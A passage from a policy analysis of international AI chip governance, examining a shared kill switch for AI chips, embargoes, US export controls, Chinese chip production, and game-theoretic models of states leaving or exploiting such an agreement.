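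Aarne and Petrie argue that states able to leave might still prefer to stay. In their model, two rival blocs choose between an agreement and a race that could end in catastrophe for both. They find that if each bloc values winning 1.5 times as highly as the present balance of power, and leaving first gives it a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the present balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, leaving is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when there is no risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% reduces that to 1, the value of staying.

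This is mildly encouraging about the United States and China. But the model has only two players, both able to race. A state without chip factories has almost no chance of winning a race, so it will probably stay however badly the agreement treats it. Negotiators would have to keep the chip-making states satisfied and would have much less reason to worry about the others.

### Approved factories as the only lawful source

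The agreement might strengthen the makers further. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register and inspect chip factories and some of the machines inside them, to keep ungoverned chips out of large clusters. Ansari describes a similar proposal for production controls, modelled on the manufacturing standards that drug factories must meet.

At present, B may build a chip factory if it can find the money, machines and engineers. Under a strict version of such a scheme, it would also need registration, and its AI chips would be unlawful without an approved security processor. B would have to apply to a body in which the existing makers would probably hold vetoes, and those makers would have a commercial reason to find fault with its security. If they refused, B's customers couldn't lawfully run its chips in a large data centre. The treaty would then give legal protection to A's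 market lead, which a competitor might otherwise have eroded.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for this. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, has never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory. Ansari suggests that restricting access to advanced lithography could play a role similar to restricting uranium enrichment, but admits that the parallel is imperfect.

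Registration would also have a disadvantage for the makers. Without an agreement, A can make as many chips as it likes without telling anyone. If inspectors visited its factories, outsiders would have a good idea of its output, and A would find it much harder to build up a secret stock that would let it leave with little loss. Fabs are difficult to hide. Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that the technology for monitoring the construction of new ones is ready, and that satellite images and electricity use can show whether an existing one has shut down. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML knows where it delivered each one.

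This is a good trade for a state that was never going to build a fab, because it gets to inspect A's factories and gives up only an option it wouldn't have used. A state that is close to making its own chips gives up much more. Inspection also doesn't reduce A's power as the only seller, and the restriction on newcomers would increase that power. China would presumably insist that its own factories be on the approved list from the start.

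### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. In a comparison updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Epoch AI also converts both totals into the number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, that would have the same processing power on paper. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much processing power as Nvidia by this measure.

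Even that figure depends heavily on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Epoch AI's estimates still put Huawei far behind Nvidia. In 2026, Nvidia has an estimated 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory may shrink to 11 times while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much computing power. Lithography explains much of this gap. SMIC's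 best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the difference. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. A megawatt would run roughly 780 H100s in Nvidia's servers, so Horinger gets only about 60% as much computing from its electricity as American equipment from 2022 would. However, Horinger uses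 Huawei's older chips, and a country with plenty of cheap electricity can tolerate some waste.

Chinese AI companies are finding these chips good enough for serious work. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, a setup that already handles large-scale user traffic, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026). The Chinese financial site 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that the newest Ascend chip reaches 33% of an unnamed competitor's throughput when reading prompts and 42% when writing answers.

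Training a new model is harder than running a finished one. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That may be changing. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek is also planning a large order of Ascend chips for a new data centre of about one gigawatt, nearly six times Horinger's present power.

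China could leave an agreement without matching Nvidia if it had enough ungoverned chips to do whatever the agreement forbade. Huawei's share of world output is therefore a poor measure of whether China could leave, though it matters a great deal to Huawei's foreign customers. At 30% of their theoretical speed, Horinger's chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 100 days, 20 times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. American companies can run much larger projects, but a cautious treaty would probably restrict one of this size too.

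### The narrowing window

Ansari argues that time is running out to govern AI through hardware. Governments can require new mechanisms in AI chips only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips. Chip production is starting to spread, developers are learning to train models across distant sites, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result.

Ansari estimates that these changes will close the window between about 2032 and 2036, and that the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Work begun in 2026 would therefore finish in 2032 at the earliest, and quite possibly in 2034 or later. On the pessimistic estimate, governed chips would become common just as the makers lost the power to impose them.

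These dates are educated guesses. On manufacturing, Epoch AI's figures support the later one, since a rival with less than a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2030 would not have ended the concentration. A forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, includes a more dramatic forecast that China will master EUV lithography and have a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030, partly because it can expand its electricity supply more easily. Pressure from Washington could speed this up. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls accelerate the rival's own innovation.

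The window closes at different times for different countries, however. Washington can no longer impose a switch on all of China's AI chips, because Huawei would leave it out of its own, but it can still offer Nvidia chips as an inducement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Most other countries have no equivalent of Huawei, so for them the window may stay open well past 2030.

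### What a second supplier changes

Suppose state C learns to make AI chips without any help from A. B still needs 25,000 new chips a year, and each chip lasts four years. If A refuses to sell and C can spare 5,000 equally good chips a year, B's stock falls to 20,000 instead of zero. If C can spare 25,000 a year, A's refusal does B no lasting harm. B's engineers would still need time to move their software to C's chips, which may be a serious obstacle for a country that has spent years working with Nvidia's tools.

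B would then depend partly on C, which could also refuse to sell. But cutting B off would require both A and C, so the blocking group for B's supply would grow from one member to two. This would help B more than another share of the key, which B couldn't use to make chips.

Huawei can't yet offer foreign buyers much of this protection. It is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026), but it has admitted that supply can't keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). For the next few years, Huawei's factories will mainly benefit China, which can bargain with Washington knowing that a US refusal to sell chips would slow its AI industry but not stop it.

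If C stayed outside the agreement and sold ungoverned chips, it would weaken both A's leverage and the switch. A hospital that feared the licensing states could buy from C, but so could the reckless laboratory that the switch was meant to stop. The key-holders therefore need C to join, and C would want a good deal because it could leave as easily as A. Once both had joined, each would have some reason to stay, because if it left, the other could leave too. B could choose between sellers but still could not leave.

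## Withholding future chips, repairs and updates

A state that makes chips has supply leverage over its customers. It can refuse their next order, or stop supplying the parts, repairs and software updates that keep older chips useful. It can do this without a cryptographic key and without interfering with the chips customers already own.

### How an embargo differs from a switch

| | Kill switch | Embargo |
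|---|---|---|
| Speed | Chips stop within one licence period | Shortages grow over months and years |
| Chips already owned | Stop working | Keep working until they wear out |
| Reversal | A new licence restarts them | The buyer has to order, wait for and install the missing chips |
| Precision | Can single out one owner if each chip has its own licence | Usually covers a country or a company, and smugglers get round it |
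| Visibility | Can look like a technical fault | Usually public, though slow paperwork can disguise it |

An embargo does harm more slowly than a kill switch, but the harm lasts longer. When a dispute ends, the signers can restart a stopped chip within hours. After a two-year embargo, a state has to wait behind other customers for the chips it missed, then find the buildings and electricity to run them. It may also have spent those two years building its own chip industry, which would outlast the embargo.

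Easy reversal makes a switch less destructive but more tempting to use. A government that can undo the damage in an afternoon may make threats that it would never make if they meant years of lost trade. Using the switch also costs the government's own chipmakers less than an embargo would, at least the first time, because the stopped chips have already been paid for, while an embargo costs chipmakers the sales it blocks. After the first use, other foreign customers would start looking for a different supplier.

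Smugglers can also get around embargoes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. Operating licences could have made any smuggled chips useless.

Governments normally announce embargoes because exporters have to know the rules. But an official can also leave an export application unanswered for months, and the buyer can't easily tell whether it has been refused or is just delayed by a backlog. A missing operating licence is just as ambiguous, though the buyer notices its effects much sooner.

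### What a cut-off state would lose

According to Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that the world's total capacity grows at the same rate and that nobody retires any chips. A state that starts with a share *s* and gets no new chips will have, after *t* years, a share of

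*s* / 2.5<sup>*t*</sup>.

A state that starts with 10% therefore has 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. If the world began with 100 units of computing, 10 of them in the state, the world would have 625 after two years and the state would still have 10, so its hospitals and banks could carry on as before. A switch with weekly licences would cut the state's computing to zero within a week, whereas an embargo would reduce its share only to 9.8% in that time.

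You's estimate is for new sales, but the example depends on growth in the total stock. If sales keep growing this fast, the two rates converge, because most existing chips will then be recent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13.3 million. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the total reaches 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. A state with 2 million of the original 20 million would have 3.8% of the total on the first date and 1.5% on the second, slightly less than in the simpler calculation.

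Other assumptions change the result more.

| Assumption | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year (the main example) | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Growth slows to 1.5-fold | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Growth returns to 3.3-fold, the average since 2022 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 2.5-fold, and a quarter of the state's original chips wear out each year | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| 2.5-fold, and the state's own factories raise its capacity by half each year | 6.0% | 3.6% |
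| 4.6-fold, the recent growth in capacity to run AI agents | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The 3.3-fold average comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. A slowdown to 1.5-fold is hypothetical, but growth has already fallen from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

The last row uses Li's estimate from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Ordinary computing capacity, counted in raw calculations, grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Newer chips are especially good at running AI agents, so a state with only old chips falls behind faster at this work than in ordinary computing capacity.

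Wear is harder to estimate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, its engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 220 of them to faults in the GPUs or their high-bandwidth memory. That rate is equivalent to about nine such faults a year for every 100 chips. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so assuming that a quarter of the stock is lost each year is pessimistic unless the owner also discards outdated chips.

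An embargo might also take a few months to have any effect. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes one or two quarters. If the state could still install chips it had already received, its share of the world's working capacity would not begin to fall until three to six months after the embargo started.

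China has about 10% of the computing capacity added since 2022, so it roughly matches the state in the example. If it also held 10% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, it would have had 2 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's expected output of 880,000 in 2026 would raise that by 44%. China therefore belongs near the row with domestic factories, as long as Huawei can get enough memory.

How much a fall from 10% to 1.6% of the world's computing would harm a state depends on what it wants its chips for. The chips would still serve a tax office as well as before. The fall would matter much more to a state trying to train leading models or keep up with a rival's military AI, which would lose nine-tenths of its share in about two and a half years. For that state, the faster the world's computing grows, the less a kill switch adds to what an embargo could already do.

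### Export controls without a chip key

The United States uses chip supply as leverage through export licences, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues. An export licence only permits a sale, so a chip will run whether or not its seller had one.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 close allies almost unrestricted access. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, most other countries would each have had a basic allowance equivalent to 49,901 H100s until the end of 2027. CSIS calculated that this would buy about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the still newer GB300s. The allowance was set in computing power, so buying fewer, better chips wouldn't have reduced what a country could do with it. But if world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year,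 a country that used its whole allowance at once would see its share fall by 84% in two years, so a cap that looked generous would work much like an embargo.

CSIS predicted that countries in this middle group would resent depending on "Washington's goodwill" and that some would try to build AI industries that relied on it less. The rule didn't last long enough to test the prediction. In May 2025, under a new president and amid protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

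The United States has also adjusted the flow of chips to China without stopping it. In January 2026, BIS began considering applications to export certain chips there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sales of a product to China could not exceed half of its American sales, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. A buyer under such a system gets useful hardware but can never be sure that the next shipment will arrive.

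These rules govern sales, but the US government also claims some authority over chips after delivery. In late May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even if those companies operated elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that, "until further notice from BIS", the reminder did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips. American export law forbids people to use or service goods that they know were exported illegally, so operators with such chips could legally keep using them only while BIS allowed it.

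A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, explains that suppliers of AI chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS said the rule was meant to stop such companies from getting round the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of the number in a large modern data centre.

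The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company. The rental could require a licence even if the data centre has since changed owners. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS can't switch those chips off, so it is using future shipments to control how their owners use them. Threatening to withhold chips won't work on an operator that needs no more American chips and has no business in the United States, but few large data centres fit that description. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that needs new chips every year may still prefer to comply, since a lawsuit could easily last longer than its current chips stay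 competitive.

American export controls can also cut off access to a finished AI model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, called the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

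The withdrawal lasted 19 days and was nearly as easy to reverse as a missing chip licence. It could take effect quickly because Anthropic's customers use the models over the internet and don't have their own copies. Rented computing can be cut off in the same way. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within about ten days, after Nayara went to court. A state that rents all its AI computing from American companies could lose it just as suddenly, and a share of a chip key would not help. But an order to an American company can't stop a foreign developer from running its own model on its own chips, which is where a kill switch would add the most.

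### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain can fire its nuclear missiles without American permission, but it relies on the United States to maintain them. Its four missile submarines carry American-made Trident missiles with British-built warheads. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch. The crew needs no American code, and the missiles navigate by internal instruments and the stars rather than GPS. Unlike the earlier Thor missiles, they don't require a second key held by an American officer.

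But Britain owns a share of a common pool of Trident missiles rather than a separate national stock. The pool is at Kings Bay, a US Navy base in Georgia, where British submarines collect their missiles and return them for servicing. Britain had meant to service the missiles in Scotland, but in 1982 the government chose Kings Bay to save money. Some components of the British warhead also come from the United States.

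In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party group convened by the think tank BASIC, estimated that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, Britain's nuclear force would probably last "months rather than years". This is an untested expert judgement. A submarine already on patrol could still fire, so even a complete withdrawal would take effect more slowly than a kill switch.

State B would be in a similar position if it held an equal share of the chip key and bought all its chips from A. But it would probably last longer than the British force, because an AI chip doesn't have to go back to its maker for regular servicing. A determined owner can manage for decades without the supplier's help, as Iran did with its F-14 fighters. Iran had received 79 of them before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. Iranian mechanics stripped some aircraft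 to repair others, while the government smuggled in parts and had others made in Iran. Forty years later some were still flying, although far fewer than 79.

Britain had also experienced the danger of relying on a future delivery. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, the missile it was developing itself, and arranged to buy an American one called Skybolt. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because it was expensive and had performed badly in tests, which left Britain with no successor to its ageing bombers. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had to persuade Kennedy to sell Britain the Polaris missile instead. A budget decision in Washington, which wasn't meant to punish Britain, had nearly ended its plans for an independent nuclear force. A state that closed its own chip programme in return for a share of the key would face the same risk, even with a friendly supplier.

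### The alleged F-35 kill switch

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold their countries. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the F-35's kill switch was more than a rumour, and that it would be much easier to ground the jets through the system that supplies their mission data. Hensoldt had a commercial interest in the question because it makes radars for the Eurofighter, a European competitor.

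The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 denied that the jet had a kill switch. Belgium's defence chief and the Swiss defence ministry also said that nobody could control the aircraft remotely, and nobody has published evidence to the contrary. As with Nvidia's H20, a denial can't settle the matter for a suspicious buyer, but F-35 buyers had the more obvious problem that they depended on the United States for repairs and updates.

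An F-35 relies on data files that help it recognise the radars and missiles it may meet, and American laboratories prepare these files for most foreign customers. A jet with old files can still fly, but it becomes easier to surprise and shoot down as opponents change their equipment. Most customers also draw spare parts from a shared pool that the United States manages, and they can't modify the software themselves. Israel is the main exception, because it negotiated the right to add its own systems and do more of its own maintenance.

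Parts shortages can ground F-35s even when nobody intends it. The US Government Accountability Office found that in March 2023 only about 55% of American F-35s were fit to fly at least one of their missions, and more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. A foreign air force that Washington wanted to punish would be unlikely to get better service.

The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had planned to buy 100 of the jets and had spent about $1.4 billion, but it never received the ones it had paid for. Turkish companies were making more than 900 of the F-35's parts at the time, which made the expulsion inconvenient for the United States but didn't prevent it.

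Rasmus Jarlov, then chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted helping to choose the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Danish weapons. That October, Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s. The government evidently decided that a second type of fighter, or a weaker air force, would be worse than relying on the F-35. Many buyers of AI chips would probably likewise decide that the alternatives to Nvidia are worse.

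### Whether this power is a cost of the switch

Supporters of a shared kill switch can reasonably reply to these examples that the switch does not create this leverage, because Washington could refuse to sell chips long before anyone proposed putting a key in them. A country that rejected governed chips because of the F-35 would depend just as much on the next shipment of ordinary chips.

The reply is even stronger for countries that can't buy chips freely. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If Washington were willing to let Malaysia buy only chips with a kill switch, the alternative would be no chips, so accepting the switch might give Malaysia more computing power than it could otherwise get.

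This reasoning works only if the switch leaves existing forms of dependence unchanged, and expiring firmware would change one of them. An ordinary GPU that stops receiving updates misses security fixes and may eventually be unable to run the newest software, but it keeps computing. A FlexHEG device with the three-month expiry that Aarne and Petrie suggest would lock instead. Expiry would therefore give more power to a state that supplies updates, because by stopping them it could disable chips in three months rather than waiting years for them to wear out.

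How much power A gains depends on who writes the updates as well as who signs them. Suppose A's engineers write the firmware for B's 100,000 chips, and A refuses to deliver the next version. The other four key-holders can't sign it without a copy, even if they are willing to. If any three of the five can extend the current version, B's chips keep running and A has gained little. But if the chip also requires its manufacturer's signature, the extension fails, and A has its own kill switch in addition to the shared one. Nvidia GPUs have required Nvidia's signature on some firmware since about 2014, so engineers adapting an existing chip could easily leave such a requirement in place.

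An extension also preserves any flaws in the old version. If researchers discovered a flaw that let owners evade the agreed rules, and only A had the fix, the other key-holders would have to choose between stopping B's chips and leaving the flaw open for everyone. With open firmware, engineers in other countries could write the fix themselves, provided they had the skill and could test it on the real hardware.

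The sealed enclosure around a FlexHEG chip would have a similar effect on repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing Nvidia chips that American rules barred from sale in China, and that one of them could repair up to 500 a month. Like the F-14 mechanics, these firms could make repairs because they could open the equipment and replace broken parts. Opening a FlexHEG enclosure erases the chip's keys, so B would need a workshop authorized to seal and register the device again. If all such workshops were in A, a fault as small as a broken connector could become permanent once A refused to help. Some existing tamper-detecting hardware, including IBM's security cards, also erases its secrets when its batteries run out. A governed chip that worked the same way would need a regular supply of approved batteries to keep running.

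Both features are hard to give up because they help enforce the agreed rules. Making each firmware version last two years instead of three months would give B more time to find replacements for A's engineers, but it would also let a reckless laboratory keep training under the old rules for up to two years.

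## Gaps in AI capability between the states that share keys

A state that leads in AI has power over other states even if it never withholds a chip. If state A's models are better than any other state's at research, finding software flaws and planning military operations, A has an advantage that its number of key shares doesn't reflect. The advantage may also grow. Aarne and Petrie point out that better AI can speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that those who are behind may find it practically impossible to catch up while this continues. A treaty that gave five states one vote each would keep their votes equal even if their power became less equal.

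A state that leads in AI could exploit its advantage by demanding better terms before joining, pressuring weaker key-holders afterwards, or secretly removing the controls from its own chips while other states' chips remained restricted. How far it could exploit this advantage depends largely on how well it would do without an agreement.

### When a leader would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc model, which suggested that chip-making states might prefer to stay in an agreement, makes this precise. Each bloc either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once the other bloc discovers a violation, it drops the restrictions too, and both race to develop AI. The model has three quantities:

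- *U*(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. Keeping the agreement, and with it the present balance of power, is worth 1. A *U*(W) of 1.5 therefore means that a bloc values victory one and a half times as much as the present balance.
- *P*(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems. A catastrophe is worth 0.
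- *P*(W|D) is the probability that the first bloc to defect wins the race, provided that no catastrophe happens. Losing is also worth 0.

The value of defecting first is the product of the prize, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. Cooperation holds if that is less than the value of staying:

*U*(W) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(W|D) < 1.

If *U*(W) is 1.5 and *P*(doom) is 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35. Defecting would then look worthwhile to a bloc only if *P*(W|D) were above 1/1.35, or about 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one.

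Aarne and Petrie base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher in a race without coordination, and that lesser catastrophes count too. The value of 1.5 is more doubtful, because they say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value victory at between 2 and 10. At 2, the limit on *P*(W|D) falls to 0.56, so a state would gain from defecting if its odds of winning were only slightly better than even.

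They also make an algebra mistake when they state that cooperation holds whatever the odds of winning if *P*(doom) is greater than 1/*U*(W). For a bloc that is certain to win, *P*(W|D) is 1, and their inequality then requires *P*(doom) to be greater than 1 − 1/*U*(W). If *U*(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is one-third instead of two-thirds. The two formulas agree only when *U*(W) is 2, and the published threshold falls as the prize grows, when it should rise. If *U*(W) were 10, the published formula would imply that a 10% risk of catastrophe could deter a bloc that was sure of winning, when the correct figure is 90%. The limit of 0.74 doesn't depend on this mistake.

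### Better terms on entry

The same inequality describes the decision to join, with *P*(W|D) replaced by a state's chance of winning if it stays outside. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance might join, given plausible values for the other terms. That is possible, but in their main example staying outside is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to such a state, slightly more than joining. It would join an equal agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, and a state with a 90% chance only if it put the risk above about 26%.

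These probabilities are the leader's own beliefs, and a government that thinks it is winning has every reason to believe that its laboratories are careful. It may be partly right. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to make a catastrophe less likely, an option the model leaves out. They consider the omission unimportant for the cases that interest them most, but it matters a good deal here because having that option makes staying outside more attractive to the states that are furthest ahead.

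A race is worth only 0.27 to a laggard with a 20% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. If the two sides can trade value freely, an agreement worth 1 to each gives them 2 to divide. The leader needs at least 1.08, and the laggard would accept anything over 0.27. They could settle on 1.1 for the leader and 0.9 for the laggard, or on 1.7 and 0.3.

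The voting rule would not show which of these bargains the states had struck. The treaty could give each side one vote but still favour the leader elsewhere, for instance through a larger computing allowance or an exemption for its military data centres. State B should therefore check those clauses before relying on an equal share of the key.

### Whether losing is as bad as catastrophe

The model's least realistic assumption is that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth *L* instead of 0, cooperation holds when

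(1 − *P*(doom)) × [*P*(W|D) × *U*(W) + (1 − *P*(W|D)) × *L*] < 1.

If defeat is worth half as much as the present balance of power (*L* = 0.5) and the other numbers stay the same, the limit on *P*(W|D) drops from 0.74 to 0.61. The risk of catastrophe needed to persuade a state to join an equal agreement also rises.

| Chance of winning outside | Risk needed if defeat is worth 0 | Risk needed if defeat is worth 0.5 |
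|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% | 23% |
| 90% | 26% | 29% |
| 100% | 33% | 33% |

The change makes little difference to a state that is almost sure to win. It matters most to the laggard, whose prospects without an agreement improve from 0.27 to 0.63. A laggard that could tolerate defeat has less reason to accept humiliating terms, so any agreement would be fairer. But an agreement is also less likely, because the leader now needs at least 1.17, which leaves the two sides only 0.2 to bargain over, compared with 0.65 before.

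States value defeat differently. Britain might find a world dominated by American AI tolerable, while a state whose stronger neighbour claims its territory would have good reason to value defeat at close to 0. A state that values defeat so little will accept almost any terms.

### Pressure on weaker key-holders

A powerful state can reward or punish weaker ones for how they vote, even when their votes count equally, as the United Nations Security Council shows. The council's ten elected members have one vote each and no veto. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he had ever cast, and Washington soon cut off about $70 million in annual aid. Rewards are probably more common than punishments. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that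 American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held an elected seat, and by more in years when the council had important business.

A lead in AI would give A more ways to reward or threaten the other states. C's companies might come to depend on A's models for much of their work, and A could withdraw access in a day. If A needs two of C, D and E to help it stop B's chips, and each has a 10% chance of giving in, A has about a 3% chance of success. If greater dependence on A raises each state's chance of giving in to 30%, A's chance of success rises to about 22%, even though the treaty and the number of votes haven't changed.

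A could also break into the computers that produce the signatures instead of persuading the other key-holders. Disabling two holders' signing systems would have the same effect as persuading those holders, and A could deny responsibility. Stealing two shares would be worse, because A could then license anything. Key-holders can limit the damage by keeping their signing machines off the internet, and by regularly replacing all the shares and destroying the old ones, since shares from different periods don't work together. However, a state that is well behind in AI will probably also be behind in defending its computers.

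Military pressure is harder to predict. Aarne and Petrie worry that AI could lead to technologies that undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. A key-holder may be able to refuse to sign safely only because of its armed forces. If new weapons made those forces useless, the holder would still have its share of the key but might no longer dare to refuse. Even a state that passed every test of independence when the treaty began could therefore lose that independence within ten years.

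### Escape by one state

The most dangerous use of a lead would be for one state to escape the rules while the others stay bound by them. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a flaw in the governed chips and uses it to free many of its own. It then refuses to sign any change to the rules, so the other states' chips keep enforcing the old limits, or lock if their updates expire without an extension. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

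The state that leads in AI is the most likely to find such a flaw, because good models are good at finding mistakes in software and chip designs. The same models can help repair those mistakes, and open firmware would let all five states search for them. This favours the defenders as long as whoever finds a flaw reports it. A state that found one and kept quiet would have an advantage until someone else found it too.

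In the model, escape raises *P*(W|D), the defector's chance of winning. Suppose the other states notice a violation at once and escape just as quickly, so that this chance is only 60%. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, and the leader does better to stay. If the others' chips remained bound by the old rules for months while the leader's did not, the leader's chance might be 80%. Defecting would then be worth 1.08, making it the better choice.

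For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. Its chips would provide proof of how they had been used but would never block any use, so if A cheated, the others could abandon the restrictions the day they found out. This is a problem for supporters of a shared kill switch, because a switch that can stop dangerous projects has to work even on states that no longer agree to it. But a verification agreement that everyone can drop in a day may collapse into an especially fast and dangerous race.

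A shared switch could include a release rule that lets any three of the other four states lift the limits on their chips without A's signature. This would shorten A's head start, much as removing a departing state's vote would help after an open exit. But the other states would first have to discover A's escape, and three states that simply wanted to train larger models could use the same rule to remove the limits.

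### A veto as bargaining power

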